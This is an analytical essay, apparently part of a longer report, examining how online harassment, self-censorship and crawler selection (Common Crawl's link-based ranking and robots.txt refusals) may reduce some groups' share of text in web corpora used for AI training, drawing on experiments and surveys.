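Even a perfect replication would not measure how much abuse reduces posting, because everyone in the experiment had already received the hostile tweet. If the reports only restored some of the posting that the abuse had suppressed, then the abuse reduced posting by at least as much as the reports increased it. But targets who see Twitter take their side might also become more active than they were before the attack.

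A second experiment tested support for the target more directly, in a country where posting carries more serious risks. The government there has jailed people for up to four years for posts against the regime. *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) describes the experiment, which was run with a nongovernmental organisation, but does not name the country, to protect the people involved. The organisation identified Twitter users who received abuse for opposing the government, many of them ordinary users and some with millions of followers. For a random selection of these victims, it reported an abusive post to Twitter and sent a message saying that the post was harassment and that the victim was not alone. Some victims received the message privately, and others received it as a public reply to the abuse. A control group received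 nothing.

| Compared with no support | Private message | Public message |
|---|---|---|
| Overall activity, in standard deviations | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Posts | +19% | −13% |
| Replies to other people's posts | +25% | −13% |

Public support seems to have made victims post less, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They attribute this to fear, because a public message draws attention to the victim and to anyone who sides with them. Punishment of the abusers can't explain the difference, since Twitter decided that the reported posts were not harassment and the harassers did not change their behavior.

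However, neither change in overall activity is statistically significant by itself. The p-value is 0.12 for public support and 0.11 for private support, and the private figure comes from a one-sided test, which roughly halves it. Only 97 people received the private message. The difference between private and public support is clearer, with a p-value of 0.05. So the experiment gives some evidence that the form of support matters, but much less that either form changes activity compared with doing nothing.

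It can't explain the result on Twitter in 2020 either, since nobody told those targets about the reports. But both experiments suggest that how targets react to abuse depends partly on how other people respond to it. So the same insult could keep more text out of a corpus on a site that ignores complaints, or in a country where the police read the replies.

### Targets and onlookers

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found that people used social media less when toxic content was hidden, the opposite of what we would expect if abuse drives people away. The study recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks.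 It hid them so quickly that most users would hardly have noticed.

The extension hid about 7% of what the sites would have shown and reduced the average toxicity of what users saw by 73%. Overall engagement then fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and time on YouTube fell by 6.8%. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, although people opened the site less often. Some of the lost time went to sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. Users spent 22% more time than average on a group of 38 other websites.

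This does not contradict the research on targets, because an abusive comment usually has one target and many readers. The target has reason to expect another attack after posting again, while a reader may be curious how the quarrel will end. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments underneath, though they weren't paid to do so. They did not necessarily enjoy the abuse, as there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one.

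The result is more surprising given how the classifier was trained. Its developers used published comments labelled by human raters, whose instructions described a toxic comment as one "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". The raters may have been right about what they would do as participants, but most people who see a comment on social media are only reading.

Onlookers' reactions affect a group's share of the corpus because the participation ratio depends on everyone else's output as well as the group's. Suppose abuse cuts a group's writing to 90% of what it would have been. If nobody else reacts, the ratio is 0.9, and a group that would have written 20% of the text writes 18.4%. If the abuse also leads everyone else to write 5% more, the ratio falls to 0.86 and the group's share to 17.6%. Total posting rises in this case, so a company that tracks only the total would not notice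 that the group was writing less.

The evidence that toxic content makes onlookers write more is weaker than the evidence that it makes them look more. The browser experiment's engagement index combines posts with time, viewing, reactions, clicks and advertisements, so it could fall even if people wrote just as much. But users whose extension hid toxic content also posted fewer tweets from their phones, where the extension could not operate, which suggests an effect on writing, at least on Twitter. Their own posts and comments also became 25% less toxic on Twitter and 30% less toxic on Facebook. Seeing toxic text therefore seems to make people's own writing more toxic, which would shift the tone of a corpus even if every group kept its share.

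*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), another large experiment, also found that engagement and toxicity rise and fall together. Participants shared fewer toxic posts, and the paper attributes most of the drop to their viewing fewer posts of any kind. The effect was strongest among people who most liked toxic content.

The browser experiment recruited only people who were still using the sites, so it missed anyone whom abuse had already driven away. Those former users had no way of hearing that a site had improved, since the extension changed only what its own users saw, and six weeks would have been too short for them to hear of it and come back. The experiment measures how much toxic content holds the attention of people who have stayed, and that effect could be considerable even on a site that many others have left because of such content.

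Evidence about whole communities is consistent with the idea that harassment makes its targets post less. Urbaniak and colleagues summarise a study of 180 Reddit communities by Mohan and colleagues (2017). In more than half of them, toxicity had a very strong negative correlation with the numbers of posts and of people posting. This doesn't show that toxicity reduced posting, because a community that is shrinking for other reasons may be left with its most quarrelsome members. The same review describes an experiment in which Matias (2019) displayed the rules of Reddit's science community to its users. Newcomers' participation in discussions rose by 70% on average. Most of these newcomers had probably never received abuse there, so clear rules may have reassured some who would otherwise only have read.

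Onlookers can also withdraw if they think they could be next. In the experiment with activists, a public message of support reduced likes from the victims' followers by 25% and their replies to the victims by 26%. The followers' engagement stayed low for longer than the victims' own activity did, so Ferrali and Larreguy think the followers were afraid and weren't simply responding to fewer posts. A stranger's quarrel on Facebook carries no such danger. Whether onlookers react as targets do therefore depends partly on how safe they feel, and members of a group that often receives abuse may see an attack on another member as a warning.

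### From lost activity to missing text

A corpus consists of text, and none of these studies measures how much text people failed to write.

| Study | People followed | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Smirnov and colleagues | Targets | Days with at least one edit |
| Urbaniak and colleagues | Targets | Posts and comments |
| Jiménez-Durán | Targets | Tweets and likes, converted into time |
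| Ferrali and Larreguy | Targets and followers | For targets, posts, replies and accounts followed; for followers, reactions |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Mostly onlookers | Mainly time, viewing and clicks |

The counts of Reddit posts and comments come closest to measuring how much text people write, but they treat a one-word reply and a long essay alike. An active day on Wikipedia can mean a corrected comma or a whole new article. Smirnov and colleagues counted active days because one large contribution can be worth many small ones. This is a sensible way to measure commitment, but not the number of words written.

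Still, the Wikipedia results allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose that editors in some group would each have been active on a hypothetical 20 of the next 100 days, and that each receives a toxic comment. If each loses 1.2 of those active days and writes a constant amount per active day, the participation ratio is 0.94. A group that would have written 20% of the text then writes 19%. If only one member in ten receives such a comment, the share falls to 19.9%. Over a few months, the direct effect on established contributors is likely to be small unless the abuse is frequent or severe.

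The loss of newcomers could be more serious. If toxic comments really make people 1.8 times less likely to continue, a group whose newcomers all received one would keep only 56% of those it otherwise would. If newcomers outside the group were unaffected and everyone who stayed wrote the same amount, a group that should have supplied 20% of the text from new editors would supply 12%. If only one in ten of the group's newcomers received a toxic comment, it would supply 19.3%. These figures depend on the factor of 1.8, which is uncertain. They also leave out people who saw how others were treated and never made a first edit, because no count of editors' activity can include them.

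People who send abuse appear to keep posting after they are reported. In Jiménez-Durán's experiment, reports to Twitter did not make them significantly less active, and in the experiment with activists, reporting the harassers had no effect on them either. If their posts pass the later filters, a corpus would contain the attackers' text and less of the targets'. The experiments do not show that this is inevitable, because Twitter did very little about the reports in either one.

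Newer experiments have mostly studied people other than the targets. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) mainly tests whether people who post insults post fewer of them after automated accounts reply. Its background section cites earlier psychological research in which targets of contempt tend to withdraw from social groups. Fewer insults would presumably help the targets too, but measuring how much more they would then write requires following them as well.

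The studies also reveal little about which groups lose the most. Smirnov and colleagues noticed many ethnic slurs in the toxic comments, but did not compare editors by ethnicity or gender, and Urbaniak and colleagues did not divide Reddit's users by group either. Jiménez-Durán had tried a wider list of slurs about race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, and dropped it because members of the groups concerned often use these words themselves. About 98% of the final sample contained a slur about disability that people throw at anyone, so most of its targets were probably not disabled. (Surveys do ask people about their identity and whether they censor themselves, though they rely on what people report.)

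One hint comes from another part of the same paper, in which Jiménez-Durán told some Twitter users that the company acted against 9.1% of hateful tweets and told others that it acted against 3.6%. Both figures were true, under different definitions of hate. Users from religious, racial, sexual or gender minorities who heard the higher figure spent about twice as much time on Twitter in the following week, again estimated from tweets and likes, as those who heard the lower one. But the difference was only three minutes, and the result weakens without the statistical weights that make the sample resemble Twitter's users. Among all users, which figure they heard made no significant difference.

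The activists differ from the other targets because their abusers chose them for what they had said about the government. That difference matters more for views than any demographic category. When targets chosen this way go quiet, the public record contains less criticism of the government, as in the earlier example where only the people who held V stopped posting.

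## Whether targeted groups withdraw more than others

A group can lose a larger fraction of its text than others do because more of its members receive abuse or because those who receive it cut back further, and these two differences can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that men and women would write equal amounts, that abusers target 12% of the men and 8% of the women, and that targeted men then write 10% less while targeted women write 30% less. Each group's remaining output is

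1 − (share targeted × fraction by which targets cut back)

which gives 98.8% for men and 97.6% for women. Women lose more text although fewer of them received abuse. The participation ratio is 0.988, and women's share of the text falls from 50% to 49.7%. These numbers are invented, but surveys in Norway have found the same combination of more abuse for men and stronger reactions among women.

### Who receives the abuse

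Whether women receive more abuse than men depends on the kind of abuse. *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (Stevens, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a June 2023 survey of 1,992 UK adults by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The survey covered 15 kinds of harmful content and behaviour. Overall, men and women had seen these to a similar extent. For example, 62% of women and 63% of men had seen trolling in the past year. But women were more often the direct targets of misogyny, cyberstalking and unsolicited sexual images, while men were more often the direct targets of hate speech, trolling and threats of physical violence.

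*Online Harassment, Digital Abuse, and Cyberstalking in America* (Lenhart, Ybarra and colleagues, 2016) reports similar answers from 3,002 American internet users aged 15 and over, surveyed for Data & Society, a research institute. More men than women said they had been called offensive names online (28% against 22%), but more women reported sexual harassment (10% against 5%). Among people who had experienced at least one of 11 harassing behaviours, 53% of women and 40% of men called it harassment or abuse. A survey that asks people whether they have experienced harassment will therefore make women's share of the problem look larger than a survey that lists specific acts.

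Differences by sexuality are much larger. In the 2016 survey, 61% of lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users said someone had called them offensive names, compared with 23% of heterosexual users, and LGB users were more than five times as likely to report sexual harassment. Only 151 respondents were LGB, but a later survey also found more harassment among LGB people. According to Ms. Magazine (2024), Pew reported in 2021 that 68% of LGB adults had faced online harassment, compared with 39% of straight adults.

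The evidence on race is less consistent. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of Black internet users had experienced some form of online harassment, compared with 48% of Hispanic and 41% of white users. A quarter of Black Americans said someone had targeted them because of their race or ethnicity, compared with 3% of white Americans. But in the Data & Society survey a year earlier, Black, white and Hispanic users were about equally likely to report offensive name-calling, physical threats and most other direct abuse.

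A Norwegian survey helps explain how both results could be right. In *Silenced by hate*, Fladmoe and Nadim analysed answers from 5,054 people in 2016, of whom 7.2% had received what they considered hate speech on social media. Among people with an immigrant background, 7.0% had received messages about characteristics that Norwegian law protects, such as ethnicity or religion, compared with 1.6% of everyone else. For hateful messages that concerned only other things, such as the person's arguments or occupation, the figures were 2.9% and 2.8%. So a minority can receive far more abuse about its identity than the majority does, yet report abuse at a similar rate in a survey that covers every kind of insult.

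For gender identity, the best evidence comes from posts. In *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023) compared 4,051 Twitter users who displayed their pronouns and found that those with non-binary pronouns tended to receive more toxic replies. The typical reply was harmless in every group, with a median toxicity score of 0.0048 on a scale from 0 to 1 even in the group with the worst replies. The classifier that scored the replies may also exaggerate the difference. It rated non-binary users' own tweets as more toxic even though they swore less, and Dorn and colleagues suspect that it wrongly scores the way queer people talk to each other as toxic. If many of the replies came from other queer users, the same error would inflate their scores.

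People who post more also give abusers more to respond to. Fladmoe and Nadim asked respondents how often they shared personal opinions online, on a four-point scale from "never" to "often". With each step up the scale, the odds of having received hate speech roughly tripled. People on the far left and far right had received more of it than moderates, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often people shared opinions. *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Royan, Pendergrast and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern among 359 American doctors, scientists and trainees. Of those who posted public health messages, 70% had been harassed, against 39% of those who did not. The researchers recruited on Twitter and only 46 respondents did not post such messages, so the percentages are rough.

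In Norway, women's posting fewer opinions explains little of why they receive less of some kinds of abuse than men. Women had about half the odds that men had of receiving hate speech about protected characteristics, and the odds ratio barely changed (from 0.47 to 0.52) when Fladmoe and Nadim compared men and women who shared opinions equally often. However, their four-point scale for how often people shared opinions is crude, and it can't distinguish someone who often posts about gardening from someone who often posts about abortion.

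Comparing targets with everyone else is also misleading because people who post more tend to receive more abuse. Targets could halve their posting and still post more than people who were never attacked, which would make it look as if harassment increases posting.

### How strongly each group reacts

More than a quarter of the Norwegians who had received hate speech said it had made them more reluctant to express opinions publicly. Women's odds of saying so were about 3.5 times men's when the abuse concerned their identity or appearance, and about five times when it concerned protected characteristics. These estimates come from just 179 and 73 people, respectively, but *Silencing Women?* (Nadim and Fladmoe, 2019) also found, in two large surveys, that targeted women were more likely than targeted men to become cautious, and that the gap widened as the abuse became more aggressive. More men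 than women in those surveys had experienced harassment, mainly because men received more comments about their opinions.

People with an immigrant background may also react more strongly. Half of the 14 who had received hate speech about protected characteristics became more cautious, compared with 31% of other targets, but 14 is a small sample. Fladmoe and Nadim cite a separate Norwegian study in which unpleasant or degrading comments had made 36% of people with immigrant backgrounds more cautious, compared with 19% of the majority.

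These differences apply to few people, however large they are. If 7.2% of Norwegian adults receive hate speech and somewhat over a quarter of them become more cautious as a result, harassment has directly had this effect on about 2% of adults. They probably write more than 2% of the text, since targets tend to post often, but a difference between men and women within such a small group can't change a corpus much.

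Many more people fear online harassment than experience it. In the Turing survey, women were more afraid than men of all 15 harms; for example, 47% of women and 29% of men feared trolling, although men reported more of it. When asked where their fears came from, men and women were about equally likely to name their own experience (30% of women and 29% of men), but women were more likely to name what had happened to a female friend (37% against 27%) or a public figure (35% against 26%). The most common answer for both was the media. Two groups that receive equal amounts of abuse can therefore withdraw to different degrees, because people also react to what they see happen to others like them.

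Fewer women than men were comfortable expressing political views online (23% against 40%), challenging content they disagreed with (22% against 40%) and expressing other opinions, such as views on television shows (50% against 64%). But women and men were equally comfortable sharing photos of themselves, their families or their activities. When Stevens and colleagues asked how fear of online harms affected people's behaviour, 59% of women and 41% of men said it made them less likely to share opinions.

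The Oxford Internet Survey of 2019 found no such difference between men and women. Blank, Dutton and Buettner (2021) report in *Are women more exposed to online hate speech?* that 77% of men and 74% of women agreed with the statement "I am very careful what I do or say online", a gap within the margin of error. The sample was also better than the one Stevens and colleagues used for the Turing Institute, because interviewers visited randomly selected people at home and spoke to 1,487 internet users, whereas Stevens and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys.

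The Oxford question is very broad, however. Somebody who never discusses politics and somebody who never clicks on a suspicious link could both agree that they are very careful. Men and women may be equally careful in general while women are more careful about opinions, which would fit the Turing survey's finding of a gap for opinions but not for photos. Blank and colleagues also conclude that women do not experience more hate speech than men, but they asked whether people had *seen* cruel or hateful comments or images. Their result matches the Turing survey's on seeing abuse, but it is little evidence about who receives it. The Oxford result is still evidence against any claim that British women are more guarded than men in everything they do online.

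For *Tipping point*, a report for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) surveyed journalists, activists, writers and others whose work is public between August and November 2025. Of the women, 41% said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19% said they did so at work. Among women journalists, 45% censored themselves on social media, compared with 30% in a similar survey in 2020.

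Reports of this survey give sample sizes from 641 to about 6,900. The results above describe 641 women from 119 countries, not all of whom answered every question. The researchers had 1,588 valid responses, of which 874 were complete, so they can't have analysed answers from about 6,900 people. The 2025 figure for journalists comes from 351 women, and the 2020 figure from 714.

The researchers distributed the survey through professional networks and asked people to pass it on. Women who had suffered serious abuse had more reason to take part, so the 41% may be too high for women in these professions generally. Posetti and colleagues describe the results as "not generalizable". The increase since 2020 is statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance differences between random samples, and these two samples could differ because the survey travelled through different networks.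 The survey also received complete answers from 210 men, but the report presents only the women's answers. These show that many women in public life hold back because of abuse, but not that they hold back more than their male colleagues, as they would have to for women's share of the text to change.

### When abuse and self-censorship diverge

Lenhart and colleagues asked the same Americans about abuse and self-censorship, so both can be compared for each group. The last column of the table gives the percentage who had ever decided not to post something because they worried about harassment.

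| US internet users, 2016 | Somebody called them offensive names | Held back a post |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 28% | 26% |
| Women | 22% | 29% |
| Men aged 15–29 | 47% | 33% |
| Women aged 15–29 | 42% | 41% |
| White | 24% | 28% |
| Black | 24% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 25% | 27% |
| Heterosexual | 23% | 26% |
| Lesbian, gay or bisexual | 61% | 57% |

The difference between men and women is small and not statistically significant overall. It is significant among people under 30, where more women held back even though slightly more men had been called names.

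LGB users report much more harassment and self-censorship than other users, but witnessing harassment explains only a little of the difference in self-censorship. Among all users, 34% of those who had witnessed harassment had held back a post, compared with 10% of those who had not. Since 92% of LGB users and 73% of others had witnessed it, about 32% of LGB users and 28% of others would have held back a post if nothing else mattered. The actual gap is six or seven times as wide. LGB users also received more severe abuse, which accounts for some of the gap, but LGB victims were still more likely to hold back than heterosexual victims. LGB users therefore seem to withdraw more both because they are exposed to more abuse and because they react more strongly to it.

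Racial groups that receive more harassment do not withdraw more than others. The text of the Data & Society report lists Black users among those more likely to censor themselves, but its table puts them at 23%, below white users. According to a footnote that supports the table, among victims, white people were the most likely to hold back once the researchers accounted for other factors. Yet Pew found that Black users received more harassment, and that 43% of them had felt anxious, after witnessing harassment, that the same might happen to them, compared with 33% of white users. More abuse and anxiety need not lead to more silence, since some people may have learned to expect abuse or may think the subject is too important to drop.

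About 21% of the victims in the 2016 survey had stopped using social media to protect themselves. The rate did not differ significantly by sex, age, race or sexuality, even though women were almost three times as likely as men to have felt scared. Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes a similar result from another survey. In that survey, 35% of targeted women and 16% of targeted men found their latest experience very or extremely upsetting, but equal proportions reported practical harm such as mental stress or damage to their reputation.

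The comparison of quitting rates may understate how much more often women quit than men, because Lenhart and colleagues mostly counted people as victims only if they themselves called the experience harassment or abuse. This leaves out men who shrugged off an insult. If 21% of victims of each sex quit, and 53% of women but 40% of men who experienced such behaviour count as victims, then about 11% of the women who experienced it quit, modestly more than the 8% of men.

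### From discomfort to fewer posts

The Quartz article *A new study suggests online harassment is pressuring women and minorities to self-censor* concludes from the Data & Society survey that young women and LGB people are less likely to contribute online "at all". The survey can't support this because it measured whether people had ever decided not to post something, so someone who once deleted a draft counts the same as someone who stopped posting altogether.

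Such a question can even give the highest rates of self-censorship to the people who write the most, because somebody who never posts has nothing to hold back. Only 13% of users aged 65 and over had censored themselves, compared with 38% of those aged 18 to 29. The rate was 12% among people who had not finished high school and 32% among college graduates. It seems unlikely that harassment has removed a larger share of what graduates would have written than of what people who left school early would have written. The 57% rate among LGB users may also partly reflect how much they post.

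The Turing survey's question about sharing opinions less is more useful because it is about the effect on behaviour. But "less likely" could mean almost any reduction. If men and women would otherwise write equal amounts, and the 59% of women and 41% of men who gave this answer each write 10% less, women's share of the text falls from 50% to 49.5%. If they each write half as much, it falls to 47.0%. Even that 3-point drop is much smaller than the gap between 23% and 40% suggests, because many men hold back too.

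Fear alone also can't explain why women are less comfortable with political discussion. Stevens and colleagues compared people of the same gender, age and internet use, and found that those who feared a harm were on average 25% less comfortable sharing opinions, photos or other information. If every woman were afraid and no man were, a reduction of that size would lower women's comfort from the men's level of 40% to about 30%, which is still above their actual level of 23%. But many women are not afraid and many men are, so fear of any one harm would explain only a few percentage points of the gap. Fears of several harms may add up, and the effect on political opinions may be larger than the average. It is also uncertain whether fear lowers comfort, since people who dislike arguing may be more afraid of trolls to begin with.

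In the Turing survey, men and women were equally likely to say that fear made them use social media less. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *The impact of online misogyny and sexism on participation and wellbeing* cites a 2025 survey for Amnesty International UK in which 65% of young women and 56% of young men used social media for more than four hours a day, though the women used it more passively. One in five of the women had left or avoided a platform after seeing misogynistic content. The Horizon researchers also interviewed 31 staff and students at the University of Nottingham, 26 of them women. Most of the women kept reading but avoided posting their views, so figures on user numbers or time spent online would miss some of this withdrawal.

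The only one of these studies that counted posts found little difference. In Dorn and colleagues' sample, the median number of tweets per user ranged from 4,553 to 5,676 across pronoun groups, and groups with non-binary pronouns had both the lowest and the highest medians. Cohen writes in a university press release, *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), that non-binary users "tend to be less active", but Dorn and colleagues describe binary and non-binary users as about equally active. So people who receive more toxic replies can post as much as others.

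This evidence is limited because the researchers collected tweets only from accounts that were still public in September 2022, which excluded people who had left. They sought up to 600 accounts per group and got 559 users of "he" and 377 users of "he/they/xe", the smallest group. If the missing accounts had closed or gone private, non-binary users withdrew more than the activity figures suggest. But the researchers do not explain the shortfall, and the sample of "she" users was also below 600, at 508. The tweet counts may also include years before any abuse began.

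A direct test would match people's answers about fear and harassment with their posting histories, then compare women with men, and minority groups with majority groups. None of these surveys did this.

### Time, confidence and Wikipedia's gender gap

Groups can also differ in how much they post for reasons unrelated to abuse. Unequal access can't explain the Turing result, since the men and women in that survey used the internet and social media about equally, but differences in time, interest or confidence might. Women were less comfortable than men even with sharing opinions about television, which presumably attracts less abuse than politics. This may be because abuse on one topic makes people wary of others, or because women expect others to take their opinions less seriously. One woman in Nottingham, who used to answer sexist comments in kind, mentioned the expectation that women stay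 calm and don't get into fights. That expectation also exists offline, and would discourage some women from arguing even on a website where people are polite.

Wikipedia's gender gap, with women at about 14% of editors, is the best-known case in which several such causes overlap. Smirnov and colleagues found that newcomers who received a toxic comment were 1.8 times less likely to continue, which allows a rough estimate of how much abuse could contribute. If, very unrealistically, men and women started editing in equal numbers, every woman but no man received such a comment, and the comment caused the whole 1.8-fold difference, women would be 36% of those who continued, still far above 14%. Reaching 14% would take about three such comments for every woman, each with the full effect, and none for any man.

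The same calculation can start from women's current share of 14%. Removing the abuse would raise that share to about 23% if every female newcomer had received a toxic comment and no male newcomer had, but only to 14.6% if one in ten female newcomers had. Insults to new editors alone therefore can't account for most of the gap.

Abuse could still have a larger effect on women who never edit. A woman who has heard that editors are hostile may decide not to start, and the Turing survey suggests that people often become afraid because of abuse they have only heard about. But some women never start because they lack spare time or doubt that they know enough to correct an encyclopedia, and researchers can't use editing records to tell these reasons apart.

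These causes can also reinforce each other. A person with two free hours a week may give up after an insult that someone with twenty would ignore, so assigning each cause a fixed percentage of the gap makes little sense.

### Which members fall silent

Fladmoe and Nadim's survey also offers some evidence on whether the members who withdraw hold different views from those who don't, because it recorded how often people shared opinions and where they placed themselves politically.

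Frequent posters received more hate but were less likely to become reluctant to post because of it. Among people who had received abuse about their identity or appearance, each step up a four-point scale of how often they shared opinions was associated with roughly half the odds of becoming more reluctant. This may mean that harassment mostly silences people who already wrote little. If so, the loss of text would be smaller than the number of silenced people suggests, but a growing share of what remained would come from people who post opinions often. But the survey asked about posting habits after the abuse had happened, so some people may have been infrequent posters because the abuse made them cut back.

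Political position also seems to matter. Among the same 179 people, those on the far left were more likely to become cautious than those in the centre or on the right, after the researchers accounted for gender, age and other characteristics. Selection of this kind would change the balance of opinion in a corpus. But the pattern is absent among the 127 people whose abuse concerned only things like their arguments or occupation. The result also comes from Norway in 2016, and with so few respondents, a handful of different answers could change it.

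Findings on age differ. In Norway, older targets were more likely than younger ones to become cautious, while in the American survey younger targets were more likely to have held back a post. The Norwegian question was about a lasting change and the American one about a single decision, so both findings could be true.

The interviews in Nottingham suggest that temperament matters more than opinion in whether women reply to online misogyny. Most of the women disliked it, but some argued back and others decided it was a waste of energy. A reader who saw only the replies would get a fair idea of what these women think of misogyny, but would take them to be angrier than they are. The Horizon report similarly laments that its participants' "calm and collected opinions" stay out of public view. The absence of such opinions would change the tone of a corpus more than its balance of views.

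Many of the American doctors and scientists, like the activists who opposed their government, were abused for what they had said. Of those harassed, 88% attributed it to their advocacy, on subjects such as vaccination, masks, abortion and firearm safety. Several described saying less as a result, and one wrote, "I tend to now stay out of it." Men and women in this survey were harassed at similar rates (67% and 65%), so a count of authors by gender might show no change even if many of them stopped writing. The missing text would be medical advice in favour of vaccines. Whether this would tilt the overall debate depends on what happened to people on the other side, who may also have been abused.

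## Where people go and which of their posts are collected

Most studies that count posts follow people on a single site, so they can't tell whether somebody who stopped posting there kept writing elsewhere. A corpus depends on how much of a group's text a developer can collect from all the places where its members write. Suppose a group writes 100 posts on a large site and a developer collects half of them. After a wave of abuse, members write 60 posts there and 30 on a smaller site. The developer still collects half of the posts on the large site but only a tenth of those on the smaller one, so it has 33 posts instead of 50. If nothing changes for everyone else, the participation ratio is 0.9 for the text people write and 0.66 for the text the developer collects. The second ratio could be higher than the first if people move to a site that is easier to copy.

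| Where the person writes next | Can a public crawl collect it? | Other routes into a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Private account | No | The platform's owner, if its policy allows |
| Closed group or chat | No | The owner, unless the messages are encrypted, or a member who copies them |
| Bluesky | Yes, in principle | A public feed that anyone can copy |
| Mastodon | Depends on who runs the server | Copies on other servers |
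| Personal blog | Yes, if enough links lead to it | Few |
| Nowhere | No | Only what the person wrote earlier |

No known study counts how many targets of harassment fall into each row. People who censor themselves belong in the last row, even if they log in every day.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl can't visit the whole web, so it gives priority to sites that are easy to reach by following links. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation report based partly on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, describes how this works. In August 2023 the organisation had a list of about 25 billion web addresses, from which it picked three to five billion for each monthly crawl. It relied mainly on a score for each domain (a site's registered name, such as example.org) called harmonic centrality:

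H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

Here d(u, v) is the fewest links needed to get from site u to site v, and the sum covers every site u other than v. A site that links directly to v adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to v adds nothing.

Suppose 50 blogs on the same subject all link to one another, but no outside site links to them. Each scores 49. Then a site that 100,000 others link to adds a link to one of the blogs. That blog's score rises to about 50,050, because all 100,000 sites are now two links away. The other 49 blogs rise to about 33,400 without gaining any new links. A community's score therefore depends much more on whether outsiders link to it than on how often its members link to each other. People who moved to escape abuse may not want links from outside, because strangers can follow those links too.

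The score affects both whether Common Crawl visits a domain and how many of its pages it saves. Pages that the crawler has not fetched recently get extra points, which helps obscure sites a little, but about half of each crawl still consists of pages from earlier crawls. According to a Common Crawl blog post, higher-ranked sites appear in more of the monthly archives. Baack infers from the method, rather than from a count of sites, that the crawl is less likely to include sites related to digitally marginalised communities.

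Slovakia's registry publishes every domain name, so researchers can count how many sites the crawl misses. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, drew 10,000 Slovak domains at random. Of the 7,787 that responded, 2,010 (26%) appeared in Common Crawl's lists for July to September 2026. Only 2.75% of the missing sites barred the crawler by name. Most were missing for some other reason, and a low score is a likely one. Many of the missing sites may contain very little text, so the crawl probably misses a smaller share of text than of sites. But Common Crawl also saves only a sample of pages from the sites it visits.

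*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) measures centrality differently, by how often a site lies on the shortest path of links between two others. Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia were among the most central sites, while the edge of the network included a site of personal creative writing and material for a sex-education workshop. Models trained on an equal mixture of central and peripheral pages averaged 41.4% on 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for models trained on a random selection, so developers have some reason to keep text from the edge. But the tests measured skills such as reasoning and factual knowledge, not the range of opinions a model can express. The pages also came from an existing crawl, so no method of selecting them could include a site that the crawler never visited.

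### Sites that refuse crawlers

A site's operator can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a public file called robots.txt. Blocking CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, keeps the site out of every corpus that developers build from its later crawls, while blocking GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, affects only OpenAI.

Websites began refusing crawlers much more often after OpenAI and Google announced crawler names for AI training in 2023. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 domains behind three widely used corpora, all derived from Common Crawl. The share of text from sites that fully barred at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year.

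These figures overstate what any one developer would lose, because a site counts as restricted even if it bars only one crawler. Among the largest sources of one corpus, sites that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for sites that barred Common Crawl and 4.1% for sites that barred Meta. Longpre and colleagues also found that 45–55% of the text in the three corpora came from sites whose terms of service restrict how others may use it. Most crawlers collect text regardless of such terms, though a site's owner may be able to enforce them in court.

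News sites, forums and social media drove the increase in crawling restrictions. If crawlers comply, new corpora will contain less text from these places and more from shops and organisations. This also limits how much harassment can affect a corpus, because silencing some of a forum's members doesn't change the corpus if crawlers can't collect anything from that forum.

Small sites rarely refuse AI crawlers. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report that 9.5% of the million most visited websites barred Common Crawl in August and September 2025, and 10.6% barred OpenAI's GPTBot. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% barred GPTBot. A year later, Lawenda examined 3.4 million mostly ordinary sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that only 1.3% refused AI training in any form. Popular sites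 were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to refuse as the rest, depending on the country. Someone who leaves a large platform for a small forum is therefore moving to a site that is less likely to refuse crawlers, but crawlers are also less likely to visit it.

The people who post on a site usually have no say in whether it refuses collection, and the site's owner may not have made that decision either. On the Czech list, 78% of refusals came from the default setting of a single company that hosts online shops. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a community wanted to keep its conversations out of AI training.

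Sites that refuse AI crawlers can also skew the opinions in a corpus, even without any harassment. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 3,668 news outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 58.0% of neutral outlets refused GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The share of text from outlets that the same website rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release of FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, to 0.26% in the 2025 release. The refusals may have contributed to this fall, but comparing two dates can't separate their effect from that of other changes.

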